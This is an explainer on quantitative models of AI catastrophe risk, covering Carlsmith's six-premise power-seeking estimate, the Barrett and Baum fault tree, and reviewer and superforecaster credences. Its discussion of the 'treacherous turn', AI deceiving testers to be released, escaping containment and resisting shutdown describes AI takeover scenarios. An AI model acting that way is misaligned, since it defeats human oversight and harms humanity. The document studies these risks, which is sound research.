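# Quantitative Models of AI Catastrophe Arguments: Premise Chains, Influence Diagrams and Their Critics

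## How an argument about AI catastrophe becomes a calculation

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe takes the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could do humanity lasting harm, splits it into steps or causes, and attaches a probability to each. The outcome is usually an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or another event that permanently and drastically worsens humanity's prospects. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, multiplies the probabilities of six premises. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) instead maps the debate's main hypotheses and disagreements in software that can also take probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to nuclear and aerospace engineering, and above all to the Reactor Safety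 Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, put a probability on each and combined them. The paper also explains that AI fits the method badly because nobody can list in advance most of the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail, as engineers can for a reactor.

The models address a worry about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act to reach a goal. Most goals are easier to reach with money, computing power and freedom from interference, so if a capable agent had a goal its designers did not intend, it would have a reason to gain power and to resist anyone who tried to take it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. People might permanently lose control of such agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that expert opinion on how likely this is varies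 greatly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, but treated even that as grounds for continued monitoring.

### Scenario, argument and number

Every model of this kind combines a scenario, arguments and probabilities. A scenario is a sequence of events, such as a company deploying an agent, the agent copying itself to other servers, and the engineers being unable to shut it down. An argument is a reason to believe that a step in the scenario would happen. For instance, if training rewards whatever satisfies a human reviewer, an agent may learn to trick reviewers. A probability is an estimate of how likely a step is.

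In *Arguments, scenarios and probabilities*, Verheij, Bex and colleagues draw the same distinction for evidence in criminal trials. People who reason by argument can overlook a counterargument, those who reason by scenario can fail to consider other suspects, and those who reason with numbers can break the rules of probability, as expert witnesses have done in notorious cases. The paper also cites experiments in which people believed a well-constructed false story more readily than a badly constructed true one. This matters for AI catastrophe because all the stories are about the future and some are very well constructed. Adding a detail can make a story more convincing even though it can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true.

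### The chain rule

The numbers are mostly credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody can count how often past civilisations lost control of their machines, so there is no frequency to look up. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The chain rule joins the two ideas:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

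Take three claims, with numbers invented for the purpose:

- A: a company deploys a capable agent whose goals differ from what its designers intended. P(A) = 0.5.
- B: that agent seeks power on a large scale. P(B given A) = 0.4.
- C: people never regain control of it. P(C given A and B) = 0.3.

The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. The other 94% covers the cases where no such agent exists (50%), where the agent exists but never seeks power (30%), and where it seeks power but people stop it (14%). These three outcomes and the 6% outcome form an event tree when drawn as branches from left to right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines an event tree as a map of the possible outcomes that follow a single initiating event.

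The chain rule is a theorem, so nobody disputes the multiplication. Mistakes arise when someone ignores the word "given" and estimates the probability of each claim on its own. B cannot happen without A, so B on its own has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. C cannot happen without both, so C on its own has a probability of 0.06. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 by 0.06 gives 0.006, which is ten times too low because the calculation counts the same doubts more than once. Carlsmith guards against this by making every premise after the first conditional on all the earlier ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula of the same form for misuse, which multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does.

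### The same example as a diagram

In a fault tree, the analyst puts the failure, known as the top event, at the top and traces it back to its causes through AND and OR gates. With only A, B and C, the tree is a single AND gate and adds nothing to the chain. OR gates make it more useful because they show the different ways a step can happen. People could fail to regain control because nobody notices the problem in time (say 0.2), or because somebody notices but the shutdown fails (0.125 of the remaining 0.8, which is 0.1). Together these make up the 0.3 for step C. The tree now has two complete routes to the top event, with probabilities of 4% and 2%, so better detection would reduce the risk more than a better off-switch.

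An OR gate higher up can add a different route to catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts people passively ceding control to AI systems as loss of control, as well as systems undermining that control. The chain leaves out passive ceding, so its 6% covers only one route. A reader who mistook it for the total risk would not find the error by checking the arithmetic.

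What a simple fault tree handles poorly is a cause that touches several steps at once. A Bayesian network is a diagram without loops in which each variable has a probability table conditional on the variables that point to it. Add a variable for whether companies rush their safety testing, give it a probability of 0.5, and draw arrows from it to A and to C, on the theory that a company in a hurry both misses bad goals and prepares badly for an emergency:

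| | Rushed testing | Careful testing |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| P(B given A) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(C given A and B) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| All three | about 0.10 | about 0.02 |

The two columns still average 6%, but one is now roughly 10% and the other roughly 2%, so anyone who learns which column applies should change their estimate a good deal. Inference also runs backwards, so learning that a company has deployed an agent with unintended goals raises the probability of rushed testing from 0.5 to 0.7. Jackson and colleagues name the explicit dependence between steps and the ability to update on new evidence as the two main attractions of Bayesian networks for AI risk.

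One drawback is the number of probabilities the method requires. A yes-or-no variable with arrows from three other yes-or-no variables needs eight probabilities, and one with ten such arrows needs 1,024. Experts have to supply most of them, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers among the method's weaknesses. The diagram also can't contain loops, which is awkward. A near-disaster would presumably make later testing more careful, so a modeller who wants to include that effect has to draw testing before and testing after as separate variables.

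An influence diagram uses arrows to show which quantities inform the estimates of which others, and sometimes includes decisions. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use the term in the narrower sense of decision analysis, where it means a Bayesian network plus decision nodes, whose values somebody chooses. In the example, testing becomes a rule that a government can impose or not, instead of a matter of chance. The table then compares two policies, with 10% without the rule and 2% with it. The comparison is valid only if rushed testing causes the trouble. If careless companies both rush their tests and build worse agents, forcing longer tests on them would lower the probability by less than eight percentage points.

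### Barrett and Baum's superintelligence model

Barrett and Baum, both of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied fault trees and influence diagrams to AI several years before Carlsmith's report. Their model, ASI-PATH, concerns artificial superintelligence, which is AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It follows the scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which humans build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.

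The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by such a system. Two branches meet below it at an AND gate: the superintelligence gains decisive strategic advantage, and it acts unsafely. Each branch has three conditions, and all six must hold. For the advantage:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible at all;
- somebody creates a seed AI;
- containment fails.

For the unsafe action:

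- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of the analysis that losing control of AI is not by itself a catastrophe, though they call this position contestable. Carlsmith addresses the same issue with a separate premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Two models can therefore give different probabilities for "AI catastrophe" partly because the term refers to different events in each.

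The lower layers of the tree specify the conditions. A seed AI might come from a novel design or from emulating a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form, and then running a simulation. Five kinds of intervention attach to the tree as decision nodes. Review boards could stop risky projects or insist on containment. Enhanced human abilities might let people keep pace with a slow takeoff. Enforcement by other AIs and confinement affect whether a superintelligence escapes. Encouraging safety research affects attempts to make goals safe. It has 30 separate arrows to that part of the tree because the tree repeats the same types of failure for each approach to safety, both before and during takeoff.

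Barrett and Baum's model treats each variable as true or false and assigns no probabilities. They left those to later research because they considered many parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more work. They also left part of the logic open. A seed AI might need safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to correction during takeoff, or some other safeguard, and it was unclear whether one of these would suffice or all four were necessary, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". If one is enough, disaster requires all four to fail (AND), whereas if all are necessary, a single failure is enough (OR). If each safeguard independently fails half the time, the failure rate is about 6% with an AND gate and about 94% with an OR gate, so settling which gate is right would matter more than refining the four inputs.

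Numbers arrived a year later. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the same six conditions to compare Bostrom with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They simply set three conditions to 1 and turned the writings of the two men into probabilities for the rest:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
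| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Product | about 0.51 | 0.10 |

The containment row reflects a dispute over deception. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. Goertzel expects a weaker AI to give itself away first. This is the most dramatic of the three disagreements, but it contributes only a factor of 1.2 to the fivefold gap, compared with 2.25 and 1.9 for the other rows. The factor is small partly because Baum and colleagues judged that human ability to see through an AI was only one part of containment and gave it a small effect.

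Baum and colleagues weighted the two men's positions on each row by how much they agreed with each, and arrived at about 25%. Equal weights gave 26%. Averaging the two men's final answers would instead give 31%, because weighting row by row leaves out any chance that the man who is right about one dispute is more likely to be right about the next. Baum and colleagues had no justification for the three probabilities set to 1, and thought the probability that a seed AI is created should be well below 1. They also warned that positions held by neither man could move the result to almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

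### Three purposes

A model whose result could be almost anything is nearly useless as an estimate of risk, but people have claimed other uses for such models. Baum and colleagues thought the details of their analysis were more instructive than its numbers, and Carlsmith hoped mainly to make debate more productive, not to push for a specific figure. Both are describing ways to find where people disagree, which the total shows poorly. Two people who each report 6% would spend a safety budget quite differently if one thinks safe goals are hard but containment is easy (0.6 × 0.1) and the other thinks the opposite (0.1 × 0.6).

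Estimating the risk is more demanding. The list of routes has to be nearly complete and every factor has to be roughly right, because one badly wrong factor makes the product wrong. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification because it lets decision-makers rank scenarios and see where protection would help most, but they also warn against giving a figure extra weight merely because it looks precise.

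A model of this kind can help compare interventions even when some of its probabilities are very uncertain. For example, cutting an AI off from the outside world should make containment less likely to fail, but it might also deprive the AI of the contact with people from which it could learn human values, making unsafe goals more likely. Baum and colleagues described this trade-off but did not estimate its size. If confinement affects only those two conditions, the probabilities of the model's other four cancel out when the risk with confinement is compared with the risk without it. On the paper's weighted figures, containment fails with probability 0.51 and humans fail to give the AI safe goals with probability 0.55. Confinement that cut the first probability by a fifth would raise the overall risk if it pushed the second above about 0.69. If it cut the first by half, it could not raise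 the overall risk, because the second would have to exceed 1.

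## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Unlike Barrett and Baum, who put no numbers on their many-gated tree, Carlsmith assigned his own credence to each premise in a single six-step chain. Most of his report covers arguments for and against the four middle premises, which concern incentives, alignment, damage and loss of control. The credences come near the end and reflect his views after weighing these arguments. They multiply to about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

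The estimate covers only catastrophes in which AI systems that people have lost control of take power from humanity. It excludes people using obedient AI to seize power, and AI failures that involve no power-seeking. It does not require an AI to improve itself or one system to dominate the world, conditions that Barrett and Baum adopted from Bostrom. Many systems of similar strength could together disempower humanity, much as humans have left chimpanzees with little say over the planet although no single human rules it.

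### Which systems the argument concerns

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and a system has to meet all three conditions.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give real power to whoever does them very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy. A system doesn't need all of these, and it may consist of many smaller programs working together. Carlsmith set the bar below "human-level AI" or superintelligence because he wanted a condition that any dangerous system would meet, even if some systems that met it posed little threat. A low bar makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the later ones harder, so anyone who uses a stricter definition has to re-estimate the whole chain.

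Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo does this, but a thermostat doesn't. Writing a good business plan on request doesn't by itself qualify a language model, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad enough to show what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo fails this condition because it models only the Go board.

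Capability would make power-seeking dangerous, while planning and awareness would let a system recognise that power is useful. Carlsmith thought loose use of these concepts was one of the most likely ways the argument could mislead people. Someone might grant that a system "plans" in a weak sense and then draw conclusions that hold only if it plans in a strong sense.

### Alignment on the inputs a system will meet

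Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. Power-seeking is a narrower category. An AI that runs an electricity grid might, because of faulty objectives, supply only one of the two towns it should during certain storms. That behaviour is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but the AI would be seeking power only if it did something like hack into extra computers or resist the engineers who came to replace it.

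A fully aligned system, in this restricted sense, would never seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system only has to avoid doing so on the inputs it will actually receive. A program that would rob a bank if it had access to the accounts is practically aligned if it never gets access. Engineers can therefore work on a system's circumstances and abilities as well as its objectives, for instance by building narrowly specialized systems, giving systems short-term goals, or making cooperation more rewarding than theft.

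The distinction changed how Carlsmith saw the problem. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the post that announced the report, he wrote that he had been implicitly treating alignment as finding objectives that would be safe for an arbitrarily capable system to pursue. The practical standard allows other solutions, but it is less secure, because it depends on predicting and controlling what a system will encounter after its release, and because safeguards that work on a less capable system may fail on a more capable one.

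### The six premises and their values

Each premise concerns the period up to 2070, and each credence is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Practically aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
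| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith offered little argument for the feasibility premise. He relied on his own view of AI progress and on forecasts made or collected at Open Philanthropy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares machine learning with the human brain, gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. Expert surveys were harder to use because the answers varied with how the question was asked. The median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, but the median for full automation of labour by the same year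 was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith gave the exact survey numbers little weight and invited readers to use their own estimates.

His main argument about incentives was that agents are useful. Running a company or a series of experiments requires choosing actions for their consequences in a complicated world. He also counted incentives to build agents that nobody wants for their own sake, just as there is an incentive to make flammable tables if people want tables and the cheapest ones are flammable. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do the work instead, which he took seriously because claims that a task requires some human ability have a poor record. But some collections of tools may well be APS systems themselves, such as one program that proposes business plans combined with another that predicts their earnings and a third that checks their legality.

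The alignment premise compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned systems that people would still want to use, so it could be false in two ways. Practical alignment might be manageable, or misaligned systems might be too obviously bad for anyone to want, like a cleaning robot that kills cats. Carlsmith's case for the premise starts with the difficulty of specifying objectives. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success may not determine the objective the system learns. An AI trained on mazes whose exits all have a green arrow might learn to look for green arrows, and this would become obvious only in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else. A strategically aware system might also behave well in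 tests in order to be released. But Carlsmith also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Deception seemed to him a fairly specific behaviour, because a system would have to care about what happens after its release and fool people who are looking for deception.

The trillion-dollar threshold marks a failure large enough to alarm everyone. It is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and more than the cost of Chernobyl, which Carlsmith put at about $770 billion, but far below the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated for Covid-19 in the United States. Many smaller incidents could together reach it. Carlsmith's credence is fairly high, at 65%, because the earlier premises already describe a world in which misaligned systems are tempting to use. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans,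 who will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Somebody would use them, and rivals who held back would start to lose. He leaves 35% for the premise being false because he expects smaller failures to serve as warning shots, giving people time to react, and because everyone would have strong reasons to avoid a loss on this scale.

Disempowerment is a much bigger step than a trillion dollars of damage. An AI system might need computers, money, factories and human helpers, and chip plants cost billions and are hard to hide. People would also respond with recalls, laws and treaties, as they did after nuclear accidents, which contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States. Carlsmith gave climate change as a counterexample, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and decades of scientific consensus have not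 produced a solution. A reader told him in the 2021 comments that he had not argued enough for this premise, and he broadly agreed.

He admitted that he had thought little about the last premise. The 5% allows for AI systems that would create a good future anyway, perhaps because intelligent minds tend to arrive at similar values. He thought the possibility that such values might simply be right was a poor reason for optimism. He objected to people losing power by accident, but left open whether they should one day choose to share it with AI systems.

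The running product also breaks down the other 95% of cases. No APS systems arrive in 35%, there is no strong incentive to build them in 13%, and alignment is not the problem he feared in 31%. In another 7% the damage stays below the threshold, and in 8% it exceeds the threshold but humanity keeps or regains control. In the remaining 0.3%, humanity is disempowered but this is not a catastrophe. The chain also implies a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar power-seeking disaster by 2070, which people could confirm afterward, unlike extinction.

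### How much depends on alignment

Doubling the credence for the alignment premise, from 40% to 80%, doubles the estimate to 10.3%. Doubling the credence for disempowerment has the same effect, but the other premises are already above 50% and can't be doubled. Certainty that APS systems are coming would raise the estimate only to 7.9%, and certainty about incentives alone would raise it to 6.4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the comparison between practically aligned and attractive misaligned systems, which Carlsmith found much harder to think about than full alignment.

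In practice the total would probably more than double. The last three credences already assume that alignment is much harder, but "much harder" covers a wide range. Evidence that raised someone's credence in that premise to 80% would probably also convince them that the problem is severe, and so raise their credences in damage and disempowerment. If damage rose from 65% to 75% and disempowerment from 40% to 50%, the total would be 14.8%, nearly three times the original.

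In a rougher test of his own, Carlsmith got about 1% with low estimates for the premises and about 40% with high ones. In the 2021 comments he quoted the low end as 0.1%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Multiplying six probabilities turns moderate differences in confidence about each premise into large differences in the result. If all six premises had the same credence, 46% each would give about 1%, 61% would give about 5%, and 86% would give about 40%. A person could easily drift from 61% to 86% on a claim as vague as "there will be strong incentives".

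### Carlsmith's caveats

Carlsmith's first warning was about this vagueness. The premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, which would need someone to rule on whether an incentive was "strong" or one system "much harder" to build than another. Two people who give different probabilities for the alignment premise may have different comparisons in mind. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", but gave them because he thought phrases like "significant risk" were worse. He also thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 had a clearer meaning than some of the premises. This is awkward because a decomposition is meant to replace one hard question with several easier ones.

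The 5% is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. A misaligned system might escape from a laboratory without anyone deciding to deploy it, someone might build one out of curiosity, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for these cases, an adjustment he called unprincipled. In the 2021 comments he said he didn't think they made up more than about half of the risk. The two statements are compatible, but adding two points would bring the total to about 7%, and if these cases made up half of the risk it would be about 10%.

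Carlsmith had two further doubts, which came from outside the argument. The scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences, but only hazily, so readers can't tell how much a figure such as 40% reflects the difficulty of alignment and how much he lowered it because he distrusted the whole story.

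One commenter asked Carlsmith what evidence could take him above 5% if the existing evidence could not. He answered that he would raise his estimate if the reassuring considerations came to seem weaker. He would also raise it if experts in a field as established as climate science, with models of similar quality, agreed on a higher figure, or if people who had correctly predicted such catastrophes decades ahead gave one.

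### The argument restated

Carlsmith wrote an appendix partly in response to the criticism that long chains bias the result. It reduces the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder in the sense described above (35%), and misaligned systems disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The alignment figure is lower than before because the shorter argument no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer misaligned systems would be attractive enough to deploy.

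The shorter version should give a slightly higher answer than the longer one, because it drops a requirement, so every catastrophe that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three. The half-point discrepancy is well within what Carlsmith called noise, but it shows that the numbers fit together only roughly. The near agreement is not independent support for 5%, because he had tried to make his probabilities consistent. He found the cross-check somewhat helpful but doubted that it did much to reduce bias, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

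He also turned the argument around to ask how likely things are to go well. In the three-step version, APS systems fail to arrive with probability 35%. If they do arrive, alignment is not much harder with probability 65%, and if it is, humanity still avoids catastrophe with probability 80%. These are three ways of being safe, so their contributions add:

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 0.95

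A six-step positive version also gives about 95%, necessarily, since each value is 100% minus the original one. The exercise can test whether a person who accepts "5% doom" is equally comfortable with "95% safe", and Carlsmith soon found that he wasn't.

### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that his estimate had risen since April 2021 to above 10%, but he didn't revise the six values. In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he explained the problem with the original 5%. He had put the probability of APS systems arriving at 65%, so a total of 5% implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. He didn't expect to be nearly that confident when faced with machines that outperformed humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

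In the essay, Carlsmith also considered why anyone should trust this kind of imagined fear. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith judged that his own case was different because his future self would have far more information about AI. That is reasonable, but it concerns his overall probability of catastrophe given APS systems and doesn't identify a particular premise he had got wrong.

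Faster AI progress alone can't explain a figure above 10%. Even if Carlsmith had become certain that APS systems would be feasible and that there would be strong incentives to build them, the other four values would give only 9.9%. He must also have raised at least one of the later premises, or begun to give more weight to scenarios outside the chain. Raising only the alignment premise, from 40% to 80%, would bring the estimate above 10%. So would raising each of the first five premises by at most 11 percentage points, to about 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, and leaving the sixth at 95%. Doubling the alignment premise would be a strong argument for spending more on alignment research, but the smaller increases would hardly favour one kind of work over another.

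The essay contains a test of whether such a large revision is reasonable. A person who reasons consistently can't expect their credence to rise on average, because if they did they should raise it now. Suppose someone at 5% thought there was a 60% chance of later reaching 10%. Their average future credence would then be at least 6%, which is more than their current 5%. The chance that a credence will grow by a factor of *x* can be at most 1/*x*, so Carlsmith should have thought it less than 50% likely in 2021 that his estimate would more than double, as it soon did. He allowed that he might have received enough worrying evidence in between, but thought he might have been wrong at the start.

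Revising the total first can be reasonable. If a product looks wrong, some factor is wrong or something is missing, and the product may be easier to judge than its factors. But Carlsmith published the credences so that people could disagree with him premise by premise, and neither the 2022 note nor *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives new credences for the premises. *AI Probability Trees*, an online summary with an interactive version of the model, still lists all six 2021 credences, next to a warning that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses them.

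## What reviewers, forecasters and language models answered

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, used a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions* to ask outside readers for only rough probabilities on his six premises. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, and another, an academic economist, kept theirs private. Most of the twelve were philosophers or already worked on AI risk. The two who stayed anonymous were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) dated his form 10 August, and the last review, by Ben Levinstein, appeared in July 2023, so the reviewers may have been judging the premises against different states of the technology.

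In the table, "alignment" stands for the premise that practically aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and "damage" stands for power-seeking that costs more than $1 trillion. A dash means the reviewer gave no separate figure.

| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
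| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
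| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |

Soares declined to use the six steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He made the alignment premise conditional only on APS systems being feasible, and merged everything after it into a single step. He did this partly because he thought that multiplying many stages pushes the answer down. He also expected only a narrow range of AI systems to be strong enough to cause an enormous disaster and still weak enough for people to correct. On that view, a trillion-dollar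 failure and the loss of the world are almost the same event, so estimating them separately has little point. Wallace gave no figure for the last premise. The second anonymous reviewer gave none for alignment, and complained that the framing ignored how catastrophes from misaligned AI are correlated with catastrophes from people misusing it.

### Where the reviewers part

Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two answers. He gave 0.1% for alignment, 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, and 0.5% for disempowerment, 80 times lower. He wanted a fuller positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

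Without Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer, disagreement is spread more evenly across the premises. Estimates range from 10% to 90% for feasibility and from 10% to 95% for damage. Those for alignment and disempowerment each vary by a factor of about five or six. Estimates for incentives and the last premise vary by less than a factor of two, so agreeing on either would do little to narrow the range of totals.

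Reviewers can also reach similar totals while holding quite different opinions. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both ended near 0.5%, but Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment and damage. He differed from Carlsmith in expecting APS systems later, thinking that people could correct them fairly easily, and giving only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He compared misaligned AI to China, a powerful actor whose goals he distrusted but which competition keeps in check. Garfinkel had doubts about an earlier step in the chain, because he thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

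Some of the disagreement about damage is over warning shots. The first anonymous reviewer expected them to work and gave 10%, while Kokotajlo saw many ways in which suitable warnings might never come and gave 90%. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that their totals were 2% and 65%, because smaller incidents could provide evidence about warning shots.

Some of the spread, though, may come from the wording. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's questions, Garfinkel wrote that he found it hard to give a probability for disempowerment because he wasn't sure which worlds would count. He asked about the economy in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human minds do nearly everything. Carlsmith replied that he tended to count emulated humans as human, and that a world where people had consented to trade away their power was an edge case. Two reviewers who imagined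 the same future could therefore have given quite different probabilities.

Some reviewers did not fully believe the product of their own answers. In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel said his 0.4% had surprised him and he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65% because he distrusted the multiplication.

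### The superforecasters

Most of the reviewers came from Carlsmith's own circles, so the next panel was recruited from outside them. It consisted of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, organised by the company Good Judgment. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took it over with a $231,000 contract.

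In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment labelled as AI experts, read the report and answered its questions alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise, and where other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecast. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, set those medians beside his own figures from 2021:

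| | Carlsmith | 21 forecasters alone | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their May 2023 medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, twice his 21%. They were less worried about damage, and the two differences nearly cancel, so their figures imply about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from power-seeking AI by 2070, against his 13.5%. But Carlsmith thought humanity would fail to recover in 40% of such cases, while the superforecasters put this at 5%. On these figures, the well-known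 disagreement between people worried about AI and skilled forecasters is mostly about whether humanity would recover from a very large AI disaster.

The AI experts in the group were no more alarmed than the others. When the 21 forecasters worked alone, the median total was about 0.15% among the experts and 0.35% among the rest, excluding answers without a single clear number. Discussion may have caused the later shift away from Carlsmith on the last three premises, but new forecasters had joined in the meantime, so the two columns don't cover the same group.

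On the last premise, nine of the 21 forecasters thought it at least 95% likely that permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe, while eight put this at 20% or less. When answers are this divided, the median represents neither group well and can shift a lot if a few people join or change their answers. Carlsmith considered the question largely one of ethics and was disinclined to defer to the forecasters on it. Some forecasters may also have lost track of what each answer was conditional on. One gave six answers that multiply to 0.007% but a total of 5%, and another gave answers that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. Both totals equal the forecaster's figure for disempowerment, as if that figure already covered the whole chain.

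Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecasts were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a 6% chance that loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The 40% looks strange next to the 80% for APS systems by the same date. Carlsmith pointed out that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure the difference justified so large a gap.

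### How far a panel should move anyone

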